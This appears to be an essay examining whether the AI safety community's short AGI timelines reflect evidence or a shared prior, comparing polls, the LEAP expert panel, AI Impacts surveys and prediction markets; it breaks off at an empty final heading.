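# Short AI timelines among forecasters: evidence or a shared prior?

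## What is being forecast, by whom, and what a prior is

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often the ability to do all or nearly all human work. People who study the dangers of AI and people who forecast it on public websites tend to expect that level many years sooner than other groups. In a February 2026 poll of 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields, the median date was 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders who answered in April and May.

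Both groups can use the same AI systems and read the same papers. The safety leaders may have understood something that most of the panel has missed, or they may share a starting assumption that the panel lacks. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### The target

AI that can do all or nearly all human work is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but each survey defines it differently. The February poll asked about AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers had adopted it. That includes manual work, and some respondents said they expected robots to take longer than the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute excluded physical work. It asked its panel to imagine a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional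 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

Other definitions differ more than these do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists eight concepts in use. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers checked it. Some of the concepts compare AI with a typical worker and some with the best human experts. Others depend on whether a system can pursue its own goals or take over AI research.

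Transformative AI is a different kind of target because it is defined by its effects. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant it to be more inclusive than AGI. Muehlhauser later reported, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. This may be partly because business writers call almost any useful technology transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that the changes consultants call transformative fall far short of an industrial revolution.

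Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when people use it widely, and when it shows up in productivity, jobs or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could therefore both be right.

### What a date means

A forecaster who answers "2033" is usually summarizing a spread of probability over many years, which people in the field call a timeline. The median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. The remaining 50% covers later years and the possibility that it never arrives.

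The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for enough points on their probability distributions to show how wide such a spread can be. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. A vote of the panel would decide whether it did. Assuming AGI does arrive before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Half of that conditional probability therefore falls in the 26 years between 2039 and 2065, at about 2% a year, and 2050 is hardly more likely than the years around it. The forecast would not be refuted if AGI arrived in 2041 or had still not arrived in 2051.

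The supposition also moves the date. Someone who allows a 20% chance of no AGI this century reaches an overall 50% only when the conditional figure reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. On the panel's numbers that happens around 2057. (This is rough, because each number is the middle answer to a separate question and no single expert need hold all of them.)

A group's median date is the middle of its members' median dates, so it can make the group look more certain than its members are. Half of the safety leaders' medians fell between 2031 and 2036. That narrow range measures how much the leaders differ from one another, not how uncertain each of them is. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario and one of the best-known forecasters of early dates, put a 10% chance on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

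"Short timeline" has no agreed cut-off. A median AGI date of 2035 or earlier is a convenient one, and 73% of the polled safety leaders have short timelines by that definition.

### Who is forecasting

The AI safety community consists of people who work on preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe and people who argue about it on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Some members want to halt AI development, while others work for the companies doing it. Users of forecasting platforms are a second group. They enter probabilities on Metaculus, which combines them into a community forecast. They bet play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket and Kalshi.

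Superforecasters earned the title by forecasting accurately in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within a year or so. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, suggests that they may be less prone to groupthink than subject experts, but finds limited evidence that their skill extends to AI or to distant dates. Published AI researchers know the technology at first hand. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that forecasting the technology is a different skill, since a researcher can publish papers on a single type of algorithm and never think hard about trends across the field. Staff of AI companies see the next generation of models first, and their employers gain when investors are excited. In the Forecasting Research Institute's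 spring survey, members of the public expected slower progress and smaller effects than either the experts or the superforecasters did.

One person can belong to several of these groups. Eli Lifland is a leader of Samotsvety, a team of unusually successful superforecasters, and also worked on *AI 2027*. The overlap is widest between the safety community and the platforms, and its origins are partly cultural. Much of the early AI safety community came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from the rationalists, who gather around LessWrong and care about reasoning well under uncertainty. The political scientist Philip Tetlock had already built an academic literature on forecasting tournaments when effective altruists and rationalists enthusiastically took up forecasting. Putting a number on a belief, and betting on it, became part of how they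 talked to each other.

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a forecaster who ranked first on Manifold for about a year, puts effective altruist spending on forecasting at around $100 million. It lists Metaculus, Manifold and the Forecasting Research Institute among the recipients. The essay is a polemic and doesn't break down the total, but other evidence fits its general picture. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, set up a program for forecasting grants, and a comment on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* names Metaculus and a second platform, INFER, as earlier grantees.

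When Metaculus forecasters and a group of safety researchers give similar dates, some people may be counted in both groups. 80,000 Hours finds that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. Sarma and colleagues argue that AI companies and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, and so may make the same mistakes. The overlap is probably smaller on the large real-money markets, where much of the trading is on sport and cryptocurrency prices. Effective altruist money also supported the institute whose panel gave a date of 2050, so shared funding doesn't guarantee similar dates.

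### Prior, evidence and Bayes' rule

A person's prior is the set of probabilities they hold before taking a given body of evidence into account. Updating on that evidence gives their posterior, which becomes the prior for whatever evidence comes next. Two people with different priors can see the same evidence, reason from it correctly, and still reach different probabilities.

Bayes' rule describes the step from one to the other. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false; a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, notes for a course at MIT, give the rule as:

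posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change anyone's belief in the hypothesis.

Suppose two people wonder whether the family next door has gone on holiday. Ann starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and Ben starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Both notice newspapers piling up on the step, and they agree that this has a 60% chance of happening if the family is away and a 10% chance if the family is at home, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Ann's odds become 6 to 4, or 60%, and Ben's become 6 to 19, or 24%. Ann now thinks the family has probably left and Ben thinks it probably hasn't, though they saw the same evidence and agree on how to weigh it.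 A second clue with a ratio of 4, say three evenings without a light, takes Ann to 86% and Ben to 56%. Evidence that both read alike never changes the ratio between their odds, which stays at 4.75 to 1, but enough of it brings their probabilities together by pushing both toward certainty.

Multiplying ratios like this is valid only if the clues are independent once we know whether the family is home. If Ann and Ben treat the newspapers and a neighbor's remark about the newspapers as separate clues, they count the same evidence twice.

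The same arithmetic roughly measures the disagreement over AGI. A safety leader with a median of 2033 must give at least even odds to AGI by 2039. The panel's median expert gives it about 20% (0.8 × 0.25), or odds of 1 to 4. Leaving aside the difference in definitions, their odds differ by a factor of at least four. A factor of four is smaller than the change the newspapers made to Ann's odds. A moderately different starting point would be enough to produce it, as would one substantial piece of evidence that the safety leaders had weighed and the panel had not.

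### What would make a prior specific to a community

A community-specific prior is a starting assumption about arrival dates, or about how to get from data to dates, that members of the community share and equally informed outsiders do not. The outsiders must be equally informed because differences in information could also explain a gap in forecasts. If economists who forecast 2050 moved to 2033 after a month with the safety community's reading list, information would explain the gap without a special prior. If they read everything and stayed at 2050, information could not fully explain it. Sarma et al. report that even colleagues who trained alike and study the same data often disagree widely on timelines. That counts against information as a full explanation, though it also suggests that not all such differences fall along community lines.

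The second half of the definition, about getting from data to dates, covers people who accept the same data but interpret them differently. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Two people may accept all of METR's measurements, but one takes a longer horizon as progress toward doing whole jobs, and the other takes it as progress on tidy software tasks that resemble few jobs. They attach different likelihood ratios to the same numbers. *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2019) treats this kind of difference separately from a difference in priors alone. In that paper's account, differences in priors alone put almost no limit on how people's beliefs may diverge, whereas the data still constrain the beliefs of people who reason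 from different models of the world, at least about the events each model counts as relevant. Disagreements of the latter kind ought to be easier to test, since one person's model may predict the next measurement better than the other's.

A community-specific prior differs from bias, which is a tendency to be wrong repeatedly in the same direction, and from error, which is a wrong forecast or a mistake in reasoning. It also differs from groupthink, in which members of a group suppress their doubts to avoid conflict. Any of these could have produced the prior, but so could good judgment that ran ahead of the published evidence, and the prior may be correct. Outsiders have starting assumptions too. One is that major technologies take decades to change an economy. The standard example is electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains in American factories lagged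 its adoption by two to four decades. Whether AI will follow that pattern is as open to dispute as the safety community's own assumptions.

Theorists disagree over whether people may rationally hold different priors at all. The game theorist Robert Aumann defended the view, as Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, quotes him, that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only." Others reject it. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, approaches the matter by asking where priors come from. He imagines a stage before anyone has a prior, at which a person can still hold beliefs about how nature or upbringing will hand priors out. Consistency, he argues, requires that a person's actual prior match what they would have believed at that earlier stage on learning who was to receive which prior. In symbols, for person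 *i* and event *E*:

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)

where the p's are everyone's priors and qᵢ is the earlier belief. Everyone's priors appear on the left and only one's own on the right, so once a person takes their own prior into account, nobody else's can tell them anything more about the event.

Hanson's condition is hard to meet. In his example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Under the condition, neither can think that nature was just as likely to have given each of them the other's prior. Each must believe that their own prior is correlated with the truth, and that the other's is correlated with it only to the extent that it is correlated with their own. Ordinary accidents of genes and culture don't support that belief. Someone who expects AGI early because a friend once lent them a book would have to think that the friend would have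 lent a different book if AGI had been far off. An economist who absorbed late dates in graduate school faces the same difficulty. People who think rationality allows any starting prior would presumably reject Hanson's condition, but anyone who accepts it needs a reason to think that the process behind their own prior was the better one.

Whether the community's agreement on short timelines should change an outsider's own date depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely these forecasters would be to agree on a date around 2033 if AGI is near than if it is decades away. If they would have agreed on that date in either case, the ratio is close to 1 and the outsider should not change their date, even if 2033 later turns out to be right. The agreement is informative if they would have said 2050 had the evidence pointed there, because it then reflects evidence the outsider may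 not have had time to collect.

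## What surveys report, and whether they ask the same question

The safety leaders' median of 2033 comes from people who were about to attend an invitation-only summit on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Commenters disagree about how representative the guest list was. The 59 people who let the organizers publish their answers each gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance that AGI would exist. Their answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, all earlier than the median of 2050 on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Forty-eight also gave the year by which they saw a 25% chance, and the median of those was 2030.

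Polls on the community's forums used a looser question and got similar dates. By December 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum had run *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, in which users voted on when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. The median answer was 2035. Voters had to pick from a list of years, and the options near the median were 2032, 2035 and 2037. The poll's author thinks a continuous scale would have given about 2034. The author designed the poll to match a 2023 LessWrong survey, which gave 2030.

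Forum users chose whether to vote, and the author suspects that people who work on AI were more likely to do so and expect AGI sooner than other effective altruists do. One commenter put the chance of AGI by 2035 far below 1 in 10,000 and doubted that anyone has a method for naming a median year. To illustrate, the commenter drew two years at random, 2158 and 2083, and could not say which was the better guess. The same objection applies to any survey of this kind, since respondents without a method still have to enter a number.

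The panel's 2050 estimate comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says there was little systematic work on what experts and the public believe about AI, or why. LEAP's eighth survey, which included the AGI question, ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and at least 264 experts and superforecasters took part. Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, but the superforecasters' median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

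Some LEAP members have short timelines. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes joining the panel in August 2025, five months after publishing an article that argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. LEAP's median therefore does not purely reflect views from outside the community.

### Published AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, using two descriptions of human-level AI. Some questions asked when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others asked when it will be possible, for any occupation, to build machines that carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers.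 The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it is 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between respondents can't account for a gap that large. One possible reason is that "any occupation" makes people think of the job that would be hardest to automate, while "every task" brings nothing so specific to mind.

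A second change of wording moved the answers too. Half of the respondents had to name the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being feasible. The other half had to give the probability that it would be feasible within a given number of years. If people held settled forecasts, the two methods would produce the same curve. They don't, as the raw answers show in the reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

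| Median answer in 2023 | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 20 | 30% |
| Machines can do every occupation | 70 | 2% |

In the first row, people asked for a year put a 50% chance 20 years away, but people asked for a probability gave only 30% at 20 years, and their median answer reached 50% at 40 years. The pattern also holds for individual jobs. For retail salespeople, the median answer among people asked for a probability was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of people asked for a year put the 50% chance at 2043 or sooner.

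The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged everyone's probabilities year by year. An average gives a confident minority a lot of influence. If three people out of five see a 5% chance of AGI by 2040 and the other two see a 90% chance, the average is 39% while the middle answer is 5%. Adamczewski used the middle answer, merged the task and occupation questions, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very low confidence that the middle answer is the better choice. He is somewhat more confident about merging the questions, partly because he found that people had reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date. Someone who has read that AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047 has probably seen only the task date, which is the earlier of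 the two.

Survey results also depend on who replies. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took the survey. Critics usually worry that people who expect AGI soon were keener to take part, which would make the published dates too early. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists several precautions. The project paid respondents, described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress," and looked up demographic details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected human-level AI earlier than others did. Their lower response rate pushes the published dates later.

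AI safety researchers are probably overrepresented in the sample, but there can't be many of them, because only 10.3% of respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. Even if all of those people belonged to the safety community and gave the earliest dates in the survey, removing them would move the median only to what had been the 55th percentile. On the task question, the answer rises from 20 years at the 50th percentile to 50 years at the 85th, so a move of five percentiles would probably add a few years to the median.

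AI Impacts meant the checks mainly to test whether worried researchers had inflated the estimates of extinction risk, and the checks are weaker for dates. Demographic comparisons also cannot show whether people with the same background but different opinions replied at different rates. Still, differences in who replied probably did not turn a true median in the 2080s into 2047, and the wording effects are larger than any participation effect the checks suggest.

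AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer round, with "sooner than we thought" in its title. AI Impacts released the report in September 2026, but Todd dates the survey to December 2024, so the answers were 21 months old when they came out. The median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

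### What the panel's 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists an unusual question: how likely was it that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in which year would this happen if it did? Their answer of 2050 is therefore a forecast of a vote, which might come some time after the technology because panelists would first have to see a system on sale and satisfy themselves that it meets LEAP's definition. If half of the panel were skeptical, they could delay the vote for years. The panel could also vote too early, persuaded by an impressive product that later disappoints. Delay seems more likely, but the published forecasts don't show how much delay the panelists allowed for.

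The institute describes the target in slightly different ways. In a footnote to its announcement, the target is the first year in which a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and the footnote omits the cost limit of five times human labor. Anyone who quotes LEAP's date should include the full definition.

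The median of 2050 also assumes that the vote goes in favor before 2100. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not moves the overall median to about 2057, if the probability accumulates evenly between 2050 and 2065. It probably accumulates a little faster at first, since the conditional probability grows by about 2.3 percentage points a year between 2039 and 2050 and by about 1.7 points a year between 2050 and 2065. A smoothly declining rate would put the overall median nearer to 2056. If the superforecasters' probabilities are spread in a similar way, their median moves from 2047 to about 2054.

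This correction doesn't apply to the safety leaders, who gave the year by which they put the overall chance at 50%. Correcting only the other group's figure widens the gap between the two from 17 years to about 24.

The same survey also asked about the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would reach at least level 9, where Silver places agriculture. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Part of the difference is that the 35% is a mean, which a few very confident people can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. Some experts may also think that AI could change society as much as agriculture did without passing LEAP's test for AGI. If so, the panel's timeline for transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, would be shorter than its timeline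 for AGI.

Percentages from LEAP can be easy to misread when the panel's own later opinions settle the question. *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. A commenter who looked at the full report objected that the announcement had misreported the responses. On a question of this kind, experts forecast the share of the panel that will choose "rapid," which can differ from the probability that progress will be rapid. An expert who is sure that progress will not be rapid, but who thinks a quarter of the panel will call it rapid anyway, answers 25%. An expert who gives a 25% chance to rapid progress that everyone would recognize, and no chance to anything close to it, also answers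 25%, because that is the average share this expert expects. The 23% is therefore a poor guide to how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

### How much of the gap wording can explain

The safety leaders' definition is harder to meet than LEAP's in some respects and easier in others.

| | Safety leaders' poll | LEAP | Harder to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Included | Excluded | Safety leaders' |
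| Cost | Below that of human workers | Up to five times that of human labor | Safety leaders' |
| Share of each job | All of it | 90% of useful non-physical tasks | Safety leaders' |
| Jobs covered | More than 90% of roles | Every mainly non-physical occupation | LEAP's |
| Human standard | Human workers | 90th-percentile professional | LEAP's |
| Stage | Feasible to build | On sale, and most panelists agree | LEAP's |

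Physical work is the most obvious of these differences, and it makes the gap harder to explain. One safety leader said their dates would be one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. If others would shift their dates similarly, the leaders' median for the kind of work LEAP covers would be around 2031.

The last three rows work the other way. LEAP's experts would presumably give an earlier date if AI only had to match ordinary workers in 90% of roles, without having to be sold commercially or recognized by a panel vote. But for wording to explain the whole gap, the median expert would have to see a 50% chance of meeting the safety leaders' definition by 2033. The same expert sees about a 20% chance that most of the panel will have recognized AGI by 2039. The expert would therefore have to see at least a 30% chance that it will be feasible by 2033 to automate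 more than nine-tenths of all jobs, including most manual ones, and that most of LEAP's panelists will still deny in 2039 that any commercial system meets their test for office work. Few people can consider that combination so likely.

This argument assumes that experts' answers are consistent with one another, and the 2023 survey gives reason to doubt that. Its respondents gave dates 69 years apart for two descriptions of nearly the same thing. If LEAP's panelists are as sensitive to phrasing, they could have given a much earlier date when asked the safety leaders' question, regardless of what they believe on reflection.

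The safety leaders' poll is, however, much closer in wording to the question that drew the late date from AI researchers. Both groups were asked when it will be feasible to build machines that do people's jobs better and more cheaply than they do. The leaders and half of the researchers had to say when the chance would reach 50%. The median answer from that half of the researchers was 70 years, which in 2023 meant 2093, and the median safety leader answered 2033. Researchers had to consider every occupation, while the leaders could ignore the tenth of roles that are hardest to automate, and the leaders answered more than two years later, after a good deal of progress. Someone who expects the last few jobs to be automated much later than the rest could attribute decades of the gap to these differences, but they would have to account for 60 years to close it.

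The dates in the community's polls fall within five years of each other: 2033 for more than 90% of roles, including manual work, 2035 for experts' intellectual tasks, and 2030 in the older LessWrong survey. The polls covered different groups of people, so the comparison is loose, but the researchers' answers varied by decades within a single survey.

The community's steadiness has a few possible explanations. Its members may have thought about automation for so long that phrasing no longer sways them. They may expect AI to pass all of these thresholds within a few years of one another, so the choice of threshold matters little. Or they may associate the word "AGI" with a particular date and give that date in reply to any question that resembles one about AGI. This third explanation would weaken the case for treating the polls as separate confirmations of a date. The polls alone cannot distinguish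 between the three explanations, but a survey could if it asked safety leaders about particular abilities without mentioning AGI.

Wording probably accounts for several years of the gap between the safety leaders' and LEAP's forecasts, and possibly more. The corrections that can be estimated with some confidence, for the condition in LEAP's question and for physical work, widen the gap. Allowing a few years for the panel to notice AGI and vote on it brings the gap back to roughly two decades. A better estimate would require both groups to answer both questions.

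### Uncertainty within a forecast and disagreement between forecasters

The surveys also differ in how widely their answers are spread. Safety leaders disagree little with one another about the median, but their poll only partly shows how uncertain each of them is. Their median answers of 2030 for a 25% chance and 2033 for a 50% chance suggest that a typical leader puts about a quarter of the probability into just three years, or around 8% a year. LEAP's median expert spreads a quarter of the probability over 11 years, from 2039 to 2050, and that probability is conditional on arrival this century. But the organizers of the leaders' poll did not ask for the year of a 75% chance, so the later half of the leaders' forecasts could stretch over many years, as it does for some prominent members of the community. In January 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, put a 10% chance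 on superintelligence by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2165.

The published researchers disagree widely with each other. When Adamczewski combined the task and occupation answers from 2023, the middle half of respondents gave full automation anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048. On occupations alone, estimates for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so a combined curve that passes through 50% at such a date matches almost no one's view. The curve rises slowly over many decades largely because confident people disagree, and a reader could easily mistake the slow rise for a typical researcher's own uncertainty.

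A sizable minority of ordinary AI researchers already had short timelines in 2023, on at least one phrasing of the question. Of those asked to name a year for a 50% chance that machines could do every task, about 15% gave a date no more than seven years away. That meant 2030 at the latest, which is earlier than the median safety leader's answer in 2026. The researchers' answers to that question varied so widely that hardly any would have stood out, whereas a safety leader with a median of 2050 would have been the most skeptical of the 59.

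## What prediction platforms and betting markets show

In late 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which about 1,900 people have answered, was April 15, 2030. That is about three years earlier than the polled safety leaders' median and 20 years earlier than LEAP's. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and anyone with money can bet on related questions elsewhere. These forecasts and bets could serve as a check on the safety community's dates if the people making them came from outside that community and had something to lose by being wrong.

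### From 1,900 forecasts to one date

Metaculus forecasters enter a timeline as a probability curve. Metaculus averages everyone's latest curves, giving newer ones more weight, and the community median is the median date of the averaged curve. The *n*th oldest curve gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so on a question with *N* forecasters, about √N new forecasts are enough to move the result noticeably. For the AGI question, that was about 17 people when it had 298 forecasters, and it is about 44 now that it has 1,900. The newest 60 or so forecasts carry half of the total weight, so a few dozen users who update their forecasts after every major AI release can largely set the date.

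In a betting market, a typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain by buying, and someone who thinks it is 20% expects to gain by selling. The price settles where neither side wants to trade more, so opinions count in proportion to the money behind them. The main reason to trust a price is that anyone who knows it is wrong can profit by correcting it.

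Metaculus forecasters earn points for accuracy, which gives them a reason to revise their predictions, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. On the AGI question, though, they receive no score until it resolves, which Metaculus schedules for December 24, 2199 at the latest.

### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus has two AGI questions. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system that can do four things most college graduates would find easy. It must pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. It must also use common sense to work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the math section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

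By February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick had counted three of these as done, with only the Atari game left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited them to three different models, and the question requires one system to do everything. Some of the conditions are also hard to check for reasons that have little to do with ability. The rules allow the system to have seen only a handful of SAT exams in training, and AI companies don't publish enough about their data to show whether it meets that limit. A judge can identify most chatbots by asking for something their makers forbid. Metaculus showed a median of September 3, 2027 for this question between May and October 2026. Forecasters were probably predicting when somebody would run the tests as much as when AI could pass them.

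Matthew Barnett (2020) wrote the harder question, the one with the 2030 median. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and *Forecasting AGI*, an early 2025 comparison of platforms, reproduce its criteria. One system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that uses text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it;
- control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
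- average at least 90% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and score at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of the problems on APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt.

A single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and model car criteria. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, can also resolve on a committee vote or a credible statement from the developer.

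None of the four criteria concerns cost or jobs. A system could meet them all and still be unable to work unsupervised for a week, which is why *Forecasting AGI* calls the question only a rough proxy. The question could also resolve too late, since AI might master every intellectual task before a robot can build the car. The essay judged robotics the most likely bottleneck. If it still is, the 2030 median is partly a forecast about robots, and the same forecasters might give an earlier date for AI that does only office work.

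Metaculus forecasters also predict conditions five years after AGI. In 2026, their median forecasts were that 39.7% of the US population would be in work, roughly two-thirds of today's level, and that the world economy would grow about 7.4% a year. Only 28 people answered the first question and 35 the second, and employers might be slow to adopt AI even when it could replace their staff. Even so, the answers suggest that some forecasters take AGI to mean something milder than AI that does nearly all human work.

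### How the median has moved

The general-AI question opened in August 2020. Its median forecast that year was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The later rows come from copies of the question page and from The Decoder's report.

| When | Median | Middle half of the probability | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | – | 80,000 Hours |
| Early 2022 | Mid-2057 | – | The Decoder |
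| Early 2023 | October 2031 | – | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | Metaculus |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Anthony |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| Spring 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | Metaculus |
| May to October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |
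| After November 10, 2026 | April 2030 | – | Metaculus |

Most of the change came between early 2022 and early 2023, when the median moved 25 years closer. The Decoder attributes this mainly to advances in language models. The forecast for the weakly general question moved from October 2042 to January 2026 over about the same period. Since then, the general-AI median has stayed between 2030 and 2033.

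The forecast has returned to April 2030, but that date was about five years away in early 2025 and is less than three and a half years away now, so the expected wait is shorter. The spread has also narrowed, with the middle half of the probability covering eleven and a half years in early 2025 and eight and a half in the latest quartiles, which go with the November 2030 median. The early 2025 forecast also gave a 25% chance of AGI by October 10, 2026. The question was still open after that date, which is only weak evidence against the forecast.

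The median moved out to 2033 and back in less than two years. Forecasters may have been responding sensibly to news, but with these weights, a change in who submitted forecasts that month could produce a similar curve.

### Play money

Manifold's main AGI market, *AGI When*, has about 1,100 traders, who bet on the year an AI will pass a demanding Turing test. Manifold showed a headline forecast of 2032 in December 2025, 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 in May. The Metaculus median barely moved over those months.

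Few people can have changed their minds about AI by 14 years in five months, and part of the shift comes from how the headline is calculated. The market's creator wanted to find the Manifold community's median, but the headline is a mean. One user noticed that it showed 2031 while traders put a 62% chance on the years 2025 to 2029. The final option, 2049, also stands for every later year. For the mean to reach 2046, traders must have put something like 80% of the probability on that option. Perhaps they had decided that nobody would ever run the test. Commenters knew of no planned tests apart from one tied to a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and they doubted that any company would train an AI to lie well enough to pass.

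On a separate set of Manifold markets, traders bet on whether AGI would arrive before each coming year. *Forecasting AGI* reports that in early 2025 they gave it a 14% chance of arriving that year and a 47% chance of arriving before 2028. The creator then deleted their account, and traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026* had to discuss how the markets should resolve. One suggestion was to copy the Turing test market. The resolution of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* depended on agreement among industry experts, and a trader who wanted to bet on it objected that those experts are biased.

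### Real money

The AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest real-money exchanges, are about one company, OpenAI. In spring 2026, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI*, the crypto wallet Solflare's listing of the Kalshi contracts, showed prices of 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. Despite the title, the contracts pay if OpenAI *announces* that it has achieved AGI. Polymarket's contract has a similar rule, and its price in June was 12%, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027*.

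*Forecasting AGI* says it would not be surprising if OpenAI announced AGI as marketing without having achieved it, and concludes that these prices probably overstate the chance that OpenAI achieves AGI. AGI could also arrive without a qualifying announcement if another company built it first or OpenAI had reasons to keep quiet. In early 2025, Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, which the two companies had reportedly defined as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. The timing of an announcement could therefore depend on legal considerations as much as on technical progress.

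The Metaculus forecast from about the same time implied a roughly 30% chance that anyone would build general AI by the end of 2029, while traders paid 44 cents for a contract on an announcement by OpenAI alone. The traders may have been more optimistic about AI, or they may have thought an announcement was easier to produce than a robot that can assemble a model car, which the Metaculus question requires. The price may also have been too high, with nobody finding it worthwhile to correct it.

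### Why a wrong price can last

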